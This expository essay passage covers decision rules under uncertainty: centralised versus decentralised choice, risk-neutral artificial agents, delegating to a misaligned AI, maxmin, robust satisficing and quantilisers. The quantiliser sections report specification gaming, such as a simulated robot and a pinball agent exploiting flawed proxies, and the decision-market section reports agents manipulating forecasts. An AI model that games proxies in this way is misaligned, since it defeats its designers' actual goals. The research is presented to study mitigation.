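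The centre has to be able to take in and use all this information. Liu and colleagues accept that a centre which reads everything has an advantage, because passing information through intermediaries can lose some of it but cannot add any. But an AI agent can read only a limited amount of text at once. One that could read 100,000 words could take 1,000-word reports from at most 100 others. Layers of intermediaries would let it draw on more reports, but each layer may lose or distort some detail. The centre's advantage also depends on its drawing the right conclusions. If it takes noisy estimates at face value, it can do worse as its list of options grows, as the foundation did.

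A group may be able to pool its information without giving it all to one analyst. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a decision-maker choosing between two urns, each of which might be the kind it wanted. Several agents with private clues took turns revising a shared forecast, and their rewards were designed to make accurate forecasting their best strategy. The system learned to choose as efficiently as a single agent that received all the clues.

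The rewards worked only if the decision-maker sometimes chose an urn at random. When it always took the urn with the best forecast, agents learned to manipulate the forecasts, although the choices were often still good. The decision-maker always made the final choice for everyone, so the result is about spreading out information rather than authority.

### When a compromise is better than separate choices

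A central decision-maker can sometimes help even if it learns nothing new about the world. Manski (2010), in *When consensus choice dominates individualism*, considers people who want the same thing but disagree about the facts. Under certain conditions, whatever the facts turn out to be, these people do better on average if everyone takes the mean of the actions they would have chosen separately.

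One of his examples involves farms that have to decide how much to plant before they know the crop's price. If a farm plants x and the price is s, its profit is

s × ln(x + 1) − x

A farmer who expects a price of p maximises expected profit by planting p − 1. Suppose one farmer expects a price of 2 and plants 1, while another expects 6 and plants 5. Their compromise is to plant 3 each.

| True price | Average profit if they plant 1 and 5 | Profit of each if both plant 3 |
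|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 2.55 |
| 6 | 4.45 | 5.32 |

The compromise gives a higher average at every price, even when one of the farms was exactly right. This is because the profit function is concave, so each extra unit planted adds less profit than the one before. The fifth unit on one farm adds less than a second unit would on the other, so moving that unit to the other farm raises the total.

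The result depends on three conditions: intermediate choices are possible, everyone has the same payoff function, and that function is concave. A scientist who must either publish a dangerous discovery or keep it secret has no intermediate choice. If one driver wants to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average of their choices would hit the obstacle. Manski shows that the payoff functions can differ a little, as long as they are all close to one concave function.

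Not everyone will want the compromise, even when all the conditions hold. If the price is 6, the farm that expected 6 would have made 5.75 alone but makes only 5.32 by planting 3. Before the price is known, each farm prefers its own plan. Manski proposes sharing out the profits afterwards so that each farm gets at least what it would have made alone. The farms can always afford this because the compromise never lowers their total profit. Sharing requires payoffs that can be transferred between people, which is possible with money but not with, say, years of life.

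Manski also considers whether the farms could share their data instead of compromising. This would work if they disagree only because they have seen different data, since they would then reach the same conclusion independently. If they interpret the same data differently, they will go on disagreeing, and the compromise still helps.

The theorem supports averaging people's choices rather than giving one of them the power to decide. If one of the two farms, picked at random, decided for both, their average profit would be the same as if each had decided for itself, but they would always make the same mistake. At a price of 4, they would have an even chance of making 1.77 each or 2.17 each, which averages 1.97.

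A compromise also does little to reduce the loss from a shared error. Suppose the farms expect prices of 10 and 12 and the true price is 2. They lose an average of 5.21 each if they decide separately and 5.20 each if they decide together. A farm that knew the price would have made a profit of 0.39.

### One mistake in every region

Under Manski's conditions, the planner should give everyone the same treatment rather than diversify. He notes that diversification can be worthwhile in other problems, such as those with no intermediate choices. In many regulatory decisions, for example, a government either approves a product or bans it.

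Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci (2010), in *Centralization versus Decentralization as a Risk-Return Trade-Off*, analyse such decisions. A central agency pools its experts and so makes fewer mistakes, but each mistake affects everyone. Separate agencies make more mistakes, and each affects only one region. An earlier draft, *Multilevel Governance and Risk Diversification* (2007), sets out a model in which every expert has the same probability p of being right. The centre follows the majority of all the experts. Under full decentralisation, each region has one expert and follows her advice. Society's welfare is

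W = R − λV

where R is the expected return, V is its variance and λ is how much society dislikes risk.

Suppose nine experts are each right 60% of the time, and a right decision everywhere is worth 1. A centre that follows the majority of them is right 73% of the time, so its expected return is 0.73, compared with 0.60 for nine separate agencies. But the variance is about 0.196 with the centre and only 0.027 with separate agencies, because the regions' mistakes are independent and rarely happen all at once. Society should therefore decentralise if λ, the weight it puts on variance, is above about 0.8.

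If there are nine experts and each is right 90% of the time, the centre is right 99.9% of the time. It has a higher expected return and a lower variance than independent decision-makers, so it is better however much society dislikes risk. The centre's variance becomes lower once each expert is right about 80% of the time, or at a lower accuracy if there are more experts. Diversification is therefore most useful when nobody understands the problem well. It also matters more when the stakes are high, since doubling the value of a right decision doubles the expected return but quadruples the variance.

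So far, the model has assumed that each region's decision affects only that region. When one region's decision affects the others, the best structure depends on how many of the regions' decisions need to be right. The next table uses nine experts who are each right 60% of the time.

| What a good outcome requires | Example | Chance with a centre | Chance with nine separate agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
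| One region decides rightly | Saving a species from extinction | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Most regions decide rightly | A threat that most regions together can avert | 73% | 73% |
| Every region decides rightly | Containing an epidemic | 73% | 1% |

Having several people decide independently works well as a safeguard when only one of them needs to succeed. It works very badly when one person's mistake is enough to cause the harm, which is the situation that gives rise to the unilateralist's curse.

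A central decision-maker could also diversify, by approving a product in some regions and banning it in others. Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci think this would often meet political opposition, because the decision-maker would be giving some people the option it believed was less likely to be right. A risk-neutral maximiser would also have no reason to diversify if it expected to learn nothing from comparing the regions.

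People also judge the same arrangement differently depending on what they care about. Someone who cannot move and cares only about her own region gets a 73% chance of a good decision from the centre and a 60% chance from a local agency, so she should prefer the centre, as should everyone like her in the other regions. Someone who wants whales to survive somewhere may prefer separate agencies.

Central control can reduce the expected number of failures while raising the risk that every region fails at once. As a simpler example, suppose a central regulator decides for ten regions and is wrong 5% of the time, while ten independent regulators would each be wrong 10% of the time.

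| | One central regulator | Ten independent regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of regions that fail | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance that no region fails | 95% | 35% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 5% | one in ten billion |

The centre halves the expected number of failures and nearly always avoids failure altogether, but it has a one-in-twenty chance of failing everywhere. If ten failures are ten times as bad as one, the centre is better. If failing everywhere is worse than that, perhaps because no region would be left to help the others recover, the independent regulators may be better. If the harm from fewer than ten failures is proportional to their number, the independent regulators are better when total failure is more than 20 times as bad as a single failure.

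An expected-value maximiser has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, even if its utilities reflect how bad total failure is. If the central decision-maker thinks it is wrong 1% of the time when the true figure is 5%, it will consider itself the better choice unless total failure is more than 100 times as bad as a single failure.

The case for ten regulators depends just as much on their independence. Suppose each is still wrong 10% of the time, but there is a 5% chance that all of them rely on the same faulty study and fail together. They are then at least as likely as the centre to fail everywhere, and on average they fail twice as often. Governments that copy each other's rules or buy advice from the same few experts may lose most of the protection that separate decisions could give.

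The model covers only a single round of decisions, so it leaves out learning. If one region bans a product that its neighbours allow, all of them may learn from the results which decision was wrong. A central decision-maker that makes the same decision everywhere loses this comparison, although it could run a trial. The comparison is of little use if the harm is irreversible and appears only after most regions have acted.

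### Many artificial agents with one designer

A company that designs software for a million cars makes one decision that settles a great many small ones. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Thoma asks whether such software should be risk-neutral. In one of her examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

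Now suppose a designer has to set one policy for 100 such choices with independent outcomes. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Insisting on the certain rescue now looks unreasonable. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for its designer or a regulator should be risk-neutral in individual choices, because this almost certainly gives better results overall. An agent acting for an individual user may sometimes have to be risk-averse, as the user would be.

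It is hard to decide on whose behalf the agent acts. If each car follows its owner's attitude to risk, more people will almost certainly die in total. If all cars follow the designer's policy, some owners will face gambles they would have refused. The designer cannot defend this policy as a bargain that benefits each owner, because the owners do not gain from it in their own single decisions. Thoma does not settle this question but points out that programming agents to maximise the expected value of their objective already assumes the designer's point of view.

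Her argument that pooling removes the risk requires the outcomes to be independent, and she takes the probabilities as given. In her second example, a self-driving car is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 such cases, always staying in lane kills 300 people on average and always changing lanes kills 200. The chance that always changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7%.

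Suppose the software misjudges how fast other cars approach, so that the true chance of a crash is 0.2%. Changing lanes then kills about 400 people instead of 200. Repetition makes a toll near 400 more certain, because it averages out the luck in individual cases but not the error that all the cars share. If each of the 100,000 drivers had judged the speed independently, some would have overestimated the danger and stayed in lane.

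Even a designer whose estimate is right on average may lose the near-certainty of a better outcome that makes pooling attractive. Suppose she thinks the chance of a fatal crash is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.18%. The average is still 0.1%, so changing lanes kills 200 people on average. But the death toll is now equally likely to be about 40 or about 360, and 360 is more than would die if every car stayed in lane. Changing lanes still has the best expected value, but it is no longer almost certain to turn out better. A designer who accepted risk neutrality only because pooling made the result safe would no longer have that reason to accept it.

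### Delegating to an agent with more options

A society that hands its decisions to a single optimiser also has to consider whether the optimiser shares its goals, and what the optimiser can do that nobody could do before. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies when a person should delegate to an AI system. In its framework, the answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the options available to it.

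In one of their examples, Alice can open a box or leave it closed. It contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob is better informed because he first learns one of the two values that the box does *not* contain. If he shared her values and decided for her, she would get about 2.33 on average. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more than she does or 3 less, with equal probability, so she would get only about 1.92 if he decided. His information would raise her average by 0.33, but his different values would lower it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

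Bob would have been worth using if his values had been slightly closer or his information better. Herrmann and colleagues therefore argue that delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational even if the agent's values differ significantly from one's own. People already do this when they pay a financial adviser whose fees they would rather avoid.

Delegating *every* decision requires much more. If the agent has the same values, the person must totally trust its beliefs, which means that whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must expect that too. If the values may differ, her preferences must match the agent's almost perfectly once she knows what it believes and wants. This is because she is delegating every possible decision, and any remaining disagreement would matter in at least one of them.

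Limited delegation requires less trust than universal delegation, as a weather example shows. Alice thinks rain is 50% likely. Bob says 60% on every day that it rains and 40% on every day that it doesn't. For any simple bet on rain, Alice does at least as well by letting Bob decide as by using her own estimate. Yet she doesn't totally trust him, because when he says 60% she is certain it will rain. Letting a single optimiser choose for everyone in all matters is close to universal delegation, but letting it set only the interest rate is not. These results assume that both parties maximise expected utility and revise their beliefs correctly, so they are a benchmark rather than a description of current AI systems.

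Delegation can be worthwhile when the agent has access to more options, even if the agent knows no more than the person who delegates. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to the same three plus two more. They have the same values and beliefs, and each is offered one of their available boxes at random. Alice's boxes have expected values of 2, 0 and −1.67. Both would refuse the last, so Alice gets 0.67 on average. Bob's extra boxes are worth 2.5 and 5, so he gets 1.9 on average, and Alice would gain by delegating to him even after paying him a fee of 1.

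Herrmann and colleagues note that greater reach can also make things much worse if the extra options are bad. Bob would refuse a box that he knew to be bad, so with shared values the danger comes from boxes that he misjudges. Suppose he can also reach a sixth box that seems to be worth 5 but is really worth −100. He opens it whenever he meets it, and his average falls from 1.9 to about −15. Alice has the same beliefs and would make the same mistake, but she has no access to the box.

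## Decision rules that limit the damage from wrong estimates

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two extremes for a decision-maker who distrusts her estimates. She can stay safe by never acting, which makes her predictions useless, or she can maximise expected utility aggressively and accept a significant chance of a poor outcome. Several decision rules lie between these extremes, and each gives up some expected value to protect against error.

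### Subtracting a margin for error

One simple rule ranks options by a lower confidence bound:

lower bound = estimate − k × standard error

The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimation error, and a larger k makes the rule more cautious. If the foundation in the running example sets k at 2, it subtracts 2 from each speculative estimate and nothing from the vaccination programme's, which is exact. A speculative project then needs an estimate above 3 to win. A worthless project gets one with probability 0.00135, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is

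1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%

At face value, the foundation made the wrong choice 82% of the time.

The rule also limits how much the foundation can lose. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than k standard errors. The chosen option is then worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of the truly best option. The best option's estimate may be k standard errors too low, and the rule subtracts another k, so

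loss ≤ 2k × standard error of the best option

This formula does not include the errors of the other options. A decision-maker who understands her best option well therefore loses little, however poorly she understands the alternatives. If she used raw estimates instead, one badly understood alternative could cause a large loss.

The condition is harder to meet with more options. With ten speculative projects, there is a 21% chance that at least one estimate is more than two standard errors too high. The foundation would need a k of about 2.8 to reduce this to 2.3%, the chance for a single estimate at two standard errors.

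This caution can make the foundation miss good projects. If one speculative project were truly worth 2, twice as much as the vaccination programme, its estimate would exceed 3 only 16% of the time, so the foundation would usually reject it. The foundation would fund a project worth 5 about 98% of the time. The rule doesn't change the ranking when all the standard errors are equal, because it then subtracts the same amount from every option. It also doesn't protect against systematic bias, because a standard error usually measures only random scatter.

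A Bayesian can object that shrinkage already makes the right correction and that k is arbitrary. In the running example, setting k to 2 has the same effect as shrinkage with a prior standard deviation of about 0.71. If valuable speculative projects are more common than that prior implies, the foundation is too cautious. If it has already shrunk its estimates, subtracting a margin as well counts the same uncertainty twice. The rule is more useful to someone who knows how much her studies' results vary but has no records from which to build a prior.

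When decisions repeat, a foundation that always avoids what it doesn't understand may also never learn whether it was right to avoid it. Some algorithms that learn by trial and error instead add a margin to the estimated values of uncertain options, which leads them to try those options more often.

### Expected gain and statistical confidence

In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) study a related trade-off. An organisation has randomly assigned treatments and wants a better policy for who gets which, with an improvement that passes a statistical test on data it did not use to choose the policy. The researchers therefore consider both the expected gain and the z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error.

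Suppose a coin toss decided whether each of 200 people was treated. Half of them are in group A, where treatment adds 1 to an outcome with a standard deviation of 1. The rest are in group B, where it adds 2 to an outcome with a standard deviation of 10. The table applies the researchers' formulas, with outcomes measured from the midpoint between the treated and untreated averages.

| Share of A treated | Share of B treated | Expected gain over the coin toss | Standard error | z-score |
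|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 51% | 0.26 | 0.05 | 5.1 |

Treating everyone has the highest expected gain but would probably fail the usual test, which requires a z-score of about 2. The policy with the highest z-score treats all of group A and leaves group B almost as it was. Bastani and colleagues prove that, in general, the policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to existing practice, and any further increase in expected gain reduces the z-score. They also show that adding more people can make the gain-maximising policy less likely to pass the test.

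The policy with the highest z-score gives up about two thirds of the possible gain. This seems hard on group B, whose members benefit from treatment even if a test cannot detect it, but an organisation with real data would not know that the effect in group B is 2. Its estimate would have a standard error of 2, so an apparent benefit of that size could easily be noise. Under this method, the decision-maker chooses how much confidence to trade for expected gain.

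### Guarding against the worst distribution

A lower confidence bound requires a standard error. Under ambiguity, a decision-maker may have only a set of plausible probability distributions. Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing in 1989, values each option by its lowest expected utility across the set C:

V(a) = min over P in C of E_P[u(a)]

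The decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions and takes the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. If the correct distribution is in the set, the option's expected utility is at least that minimum. Ranking options by a lower confidence bound is a special case, in which the set allows each option's true value to be anywhere within k standard errors of its estimate.

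Maxmin fits the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's urn. For someone whose utility is linear in money, a bet on red is worth 33 dollars, while a bet on black has a minimum expected value of 0 because there may be no black balls. A bet on "red or yellow" has a minimum of 33 dollars because there may be no yellow balls, while "black or yellow" is worth 67 dollars whatever the mixture.

Maxmin can also reverse an expected-value choice. In the earlier bednet example, the expected value of donating ranged from −20 to 40 across the donor's distributions, and keeping the money was worth 0. If she gives the two extremes equal weight, she expects 10 and donates. Under maxmin, she values the donation at −20 and keeps the money. She would donate only if she could exclude every distribution in which the side effects average less than −10, even those with very little supporting evidence.

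Critics often say that judging an option by its minimum expected value across a set of probability distributions is too pessimistic. Giraud (2014), in *Second order beliefs models of choice under imprecise risk*, replies that how pessimistic this is depends on where the set comes from. If the set contains every distribution consistent with the evidence, judging by the minimum is very pessimistic. If the decision-maker has already restricted the set to a few distributions that she takes seriously, the minimum is much less extreme. Someone may also have a larger set because she knows less, not because she is more cautious.

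*The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) proposes a way to make worst-case choices less conservative. A company wants to improve the range of products in one of its shops. It has little data on the shop's customers, but it believes that the manager, who knows them, has not missed a much better range.

Suppose the current range earns 21 dollars per customer. Range X earns 34 dollars from one type of customer and 14 from another, and range Y does the reverse. The company does not know the mixture of types, so X and Y each have a worst case of 14, and under maxmin the company keeps the current range. But if no range could earn more than 26 dollars on average, each type must make up between 40% and 60% of customers, since otherwise X or Y would earn more. Range X then earns at least 22 dollars, and the company should switch. If the company is wrong to trust the manager, X could earn as little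 as 14. Sturt recommends showing decision-makers the guarantee under each possible limit on what the best range could earn, so they can see how much the guarantee depends on the limit they assume.

### Refusing free information

A person who follows maxmin may pay to avoid information. Suppose she holds the bet on "black or yellow", which she values at 67 dollars. Someone draws a ball and offers to tell her whether it is yellow, after which she can swap her bet for "red or yellow".

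1. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay 100 dollars, so swapping makes no difference.
2. If it is not yellow, she updates each of her distributions. The chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. She prefers red because its minimum is higher, so she swaps.
3. Whatever she hears, she ends up with the payoffs of "red or yellow", which she valued at only 33 dollars beforehand.

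If she foresees this, she will pay up to about 33 dollars not to hear the answer. Someone who maximises expected value with a single distribution never has this reason to refuse free information, because she expects to do at least as well by using it as by ignoring it.

One reply is that she should listen to the answer but keep to her original plan. This works if she can bind herself to the plan, because she will want to break it after hearing that the ball is not yellow. Another reply is to use what economists call a rectangular set of distributions, which prevents the conflict when the order in which information arrives is fixed. In this example, the set would have to combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red given that the ball is not yellow. It would therefore include an urn containing only red balls, although she knows that 60 of the 90 are not red. She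 would then prefer "red or yellow" from the start and give up a bet that she knows has a two-thirds chance of winning.

### Penalising ambiguity by degrees

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a less extreme rule. The decision-maker assigns a credence μ(P) to each distribution, calculates the option's expected utility under each, and applies an increasing function φ before averaging:

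V(a) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(a)])

If φ is a straight line, this ranks options by expected utility. If φ is concave, as in the earlier example that averaged square roots, the rule penalises options whose expected utility varies between distributions. The credences describe what she believes, and the shape of φ describes how much she dislikes ambiguity.

Suppose the bednet donor gives equal credence to expected values of −20 and 40, and that φ(x) = 1 − e^(−αx). The table shows the certain value she would consider just as good as donating.

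| α | Value of donating |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 |
| 0.05 | −7.1 |
| 0.2 | −16.5 |
| Rising without limit | −20 |

She stops donating when α is above about 0.024. As α rises further, the value approaches the maxmin figure. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

The rules also differ when the donor can fund part of a batch. With α at 0.05, she would reject the batch if she had to fund all of it, but would otherwise fund about 23% of it, because φ is almost straight over small amounts and the average effect is positive. A maxmin donor funds none, since even one bednet has a negative worst case. *First-Order and Second-Order Ambiguity Aversion* makes this distinction in general terms. With second-order aversion, some exposure is optimal whenever the expected outcome is positive under a suitable belief, while with first-order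 aversion the best exposure can be zero.

The smooth model requires credences over distributions, which a decision-maker under ambiguity may lack. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the model an axiomatic foundation for the case where she believes that data could reveal the true distribution. But a donor can hardly believe that about the effects of bednets over many generations.

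The economist Larry Epstein raised another objection, which Giraud discusses. An urn holds one red ball and two others that are blue or green, and a draw from a second urn determines their colours. The two balls may be one of each colour, both blue, or both green. If these results are equally likely, the overall chance of drawing blue is one third, the same as for red. But with a square-root φ, a bet of 100 dollars on blue is worth only about 22 dollars, compared with 33 for red. Epstein argued that, under the model, someone who knew all these probabilities for certain should still choose red, although the two bets then have the same known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues replied that such a person would combine the three separate distributions into one, which makes blue as good as red. The penalty should then apply only to probabilities she has had to guess.

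The smooth model also has the problem with information. With a square-root φ and equal credence in 0, 30 and 60 black balls, the bettor on Ellsberg's urn still switches from "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" when she learns that the ball is not yellow.

### Good enough under the largest error

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, argue that the world is so radically uncertain that expected-utility calculations have almost no meaning for many decisions. An alternative is robust satisficing, which means setting a requirement and choosing the option that would still meet it under the largest error. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, assess this rule for long-term policy, where operations researchers have recommended it. In Ben-Haim's version, the robustness of an option is

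robustness = (estimate − requirement) / error scale

or zero if this is negative. The error scale shows how unreliable the estimate is compared with the others. Suppose project A has an estimate of 10 and an error scale of 4, while project B has an estimate of 7 and an error scale of 1.

| Requirement | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | B |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Either |
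| 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 | A |

Expected-value maximisation picks A if the estimates are taken at face value. Robust satisficing picks B if a value of 4 is enough, because B's estimate would have to be wrong by three times its error scale before B fell short. If the requirement is more demanding, robust satisficing favours A, the riskier project, because B then has little margin for error.

Unlike Bayesian correction, robust satisficing does not require a prior. Ben-Haim shows that it still maximises the probability of meeting the requirement if the true values have distributions of the same shape, each centred on its estimate with a spread proportional to its error scale. The decision-maker need not know that shape or the absolute size of the errors. If the errors are normal and the error scales are their standard deviations, B has a 99.9% probability of meeting a requirement of 4, and A has a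 93% probability.

The first of these conditions is easy to miss. True values are centred on correct posterior means, but not necessarily on unbiased estimates, so a decision-maker who uses raw estimates tends to overstate her robustness. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes this as a systematic overvaluation that occurs whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold.

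The curse can occur with only one option. If a project is worth 0 and the foundation's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then accepting the project only when the estimate is above 1 means that accepted estimates average 1.53. Raising the threshold to 2 makes acceptance much rarer but raises this average to 2.37, because only larger errors pass the higher threshold.

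Stopping at the first "good enough" option therefore still favours overestimated ones. Take the earlier pool, in which true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A funder who reads applications until one scores above 2 will read about 13 on average. The one she accepts will have an average score of 2.6 and an average true value of 1.3. The average gap between score and true value is similar to the gap from picking the highest of about a dozen scores.

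Another objection is that the rule ignores how far a result exceeds or misses the requirement. If the requirement is 4, a good chance of 100 counts no more than the same chance of 4, and a result of 3.9 counts as the same failure as a catastrophe. This matters less when the requirement has a real meaning, such as the load a bridge must carry or the income a company needs to repay its debts. A government choosing a health budget has no such natural requirement, and the one it picks may determine the decision.

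### Sampling from trusted behaviour

The rules so far search for a single highest-ranked option. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by Jessica Taylor, describes her design for AI systems, the quantiliser. A quantiliser instead selects a random action from the top n% of a distribution, ranked by expected utility. The distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them.

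Let D(a) be the probability of action a under this baseline distribution, and let q be the fraction that the quantiliser samples from. Dividing the top fraction's probabilities by q makes them add up to 1, so the quantiliser takes any action with probability at most D(a)/q. If action a does harm c(a), which is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] × c(a) = baseline harm / q

If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster 0.1% of the time, a quantiliser with q = 1% causes one at most 10% of the time. This holds for any proxy, even one that ranks every disastrous action at the top. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score on the proxy.

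The limit is strongest for actions that are very rare in the baseline. In an earlier example, a system could raise the probability of an extreme output from one in 10^12 to one in 1,000 with almost no increase in Kullback–Leibler divergence. A quantiliser with q = 1% could raise it to at most one in 10^10.

The earlier example with three possible answers shows the effect of q. Answer C has the highest proxy score but the lowest quality, and the baseline produces it 2% of the time.

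| q | Chance of answer C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 4% | 50% | 0.65 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

As before, moderate selection improves the average but strong selection leaves mostly answer C, so the designer needs to know roughly where to stop. A quantiliser also never selects an action that its baseline never takes, even an excellent one, so a quantiliser based on human doctors will not select a treatment that no doctor would try.

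Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true performance into the proxy score and a hidden part that the designer left out. The quantiliser's guarantee requires a limit on how good the hidden part can be. Without one, a baseline's hidden benefits can offset its hidden costs and make it look harmless. Suppose half of its actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden cost of 100, so that they average zero. If the proxy favours the costly half, a quantiliser with q = 50% has an expected hidden cost of 100.

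Carey shows that either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee than quantilising if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but there is a limit to how bad it can be. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple simulated tasks. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the optimiser learned to lean and fall over. In another, the optimiser could score highly at pinball through an unintended strategy, trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers did better than the optimiser on all three tasks. A quantiliser with q = 1% did substantially better than simple imitation on the robot task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's agents only approximated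 true quantilisers because they had to learn from a limited number of human demonstrations.

MIRI says that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The basic reason is that the bound multiplies with each choice. If an agent quantilises three successive choices separately with q = 10%, a harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the baseline. Quantilising once over complete plans limits the factor to 10, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over them.

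Another objection is that an agent content with a good result might get one by building a maximiser and letting it decide. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will rarely do this if the action is rare in its baseline. If people would build a maximiser once in a million times, a quantiliser with q = 1% would do so at most once in 10,000. This reply works only if the baseline correctly describes what safe people do. Human behaviour also includes fraud and negligence, and if the proxy rewards their results, the quantiliser could make them 100 times as common.

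### Tests and small steps

A decision-maker can also try to improve the estimate before relying on it. Suppose the foundation must choose between the vaccination programme, worth 1, and a single venture that has a 10% chance of being worth 5 and is otherwise worth nothing. The venture's expected value is 0.5, so without more information the foundation funds the vaccination programme.

A perfect test would let the decision-maker fund the venture only when the venture is good. The average result would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so the test is worth up to 0.4. Now suppose the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the venture is good or bad.

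1. It is positive with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.
2. After a positive result, the chance that the venture is good is 0.08/0.26, or about 31%, and its expected value is about 1.54. The foundation funds it.
3. After a negative result, the foundation funds the vaccination programme.
4. The average result is 0.26 × 1.54 + 0.74 × 1 = 1.14, so the test is worth 0.14.

If the test were right 60% of the time, a positive result would raise the venture's expected value to only 0.71. The foundation would fund the vaccination programme whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. In this example, a test has to be right more than about 69% of the time to have any value.

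When no separate test is available, a decision-maker can sometimes learn by acting on a small scale. Suppose a government is considering a reform that is equally likely to be worth 10 a year or −12 a year for the next ten years. If it can never reverse a national reform, adopting it now has an expected value of −10. A one-year trial in a region with a tenth of the population loses 0.1 on average. If the trial succeeds, the government can adopt the reform nationally for the remaining nine years and gain 90. The expected value of the trial is therefore 0.5 × 90 − 0.1 = 44.9.

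The political economist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators mostly make policy in small steps, and often should. Cox (2019) explains in *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks* that Lindblom thought officials facing complex problems could not list all their options or agree on their values beforehand. Instead, they compare current policy with a small change to it, make the change and correct their mistakes as they appear. In doing so, they neglect important alternatives and outcomes. Some improvements also cannot be made gradually, such as switching a country's traffic to the other side of the road.

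Small steps are safe only if mistakes can be corrected. Cox points out that Lindblom's view is optimistic if a single misstep could lead to ruin, and that learning works poorly when feedback is sparse, delayed or incomplete. Even a small step can carry some risk of disaster. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin along the way is 63%.

No useful test is available for Cowen's game with the Earth or for the effects of bednets over many generations. A regional trial will also miss effects that appear only when everyone adopts a policy, such as a change in national wages.

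### When the inputs are wrong

Each of these rules requires the decision-maker to supply a number, a set or a baseline, which can also be wrong. The table shows the effect of changing one input in each of the earlier examples.

| Rule | Mistaken input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | The foundation thinks the standard error is 0.5 when it is 1 | A worthless project wins 21% of the time instead of 1.3% |
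| Maxmin | The donor's set excludes average side effects below −8, but the true figure is −30 | She donates, expecting at least 2, and the true expected value is −20 |
| Robust satisficing | Project B's error scale is really 5, not 1 | B meets a requirement of 4 only 73% of the time, and A would have met it 93% of the time |
| Quantiliser with q = 1% | The baseline causes a disaster 1% of the time, not 0.1% | The limit on disaster risk rises from 10% to 100%, so it offers no protection |
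| Buying information | The test is right 60% of the time, not 80% | Following the test gives 0.88 on average, less than the 1 available without it |

A decision-maker who worries about this can use a larger k, a wider set of distributions or a higher q. If she increases these too far, the foundation will fund only the vaccination programme, even when another project is plainly better, and the quantiliser will copy its baseline. Under maxmin, a wide enough set gives every option a terrible worst case, including keeping the money, since that also has unknown long-run effects. The rule then no longer helps her choose. To decide how much caution is enough, she has to estimate how wrong her inputs could be.
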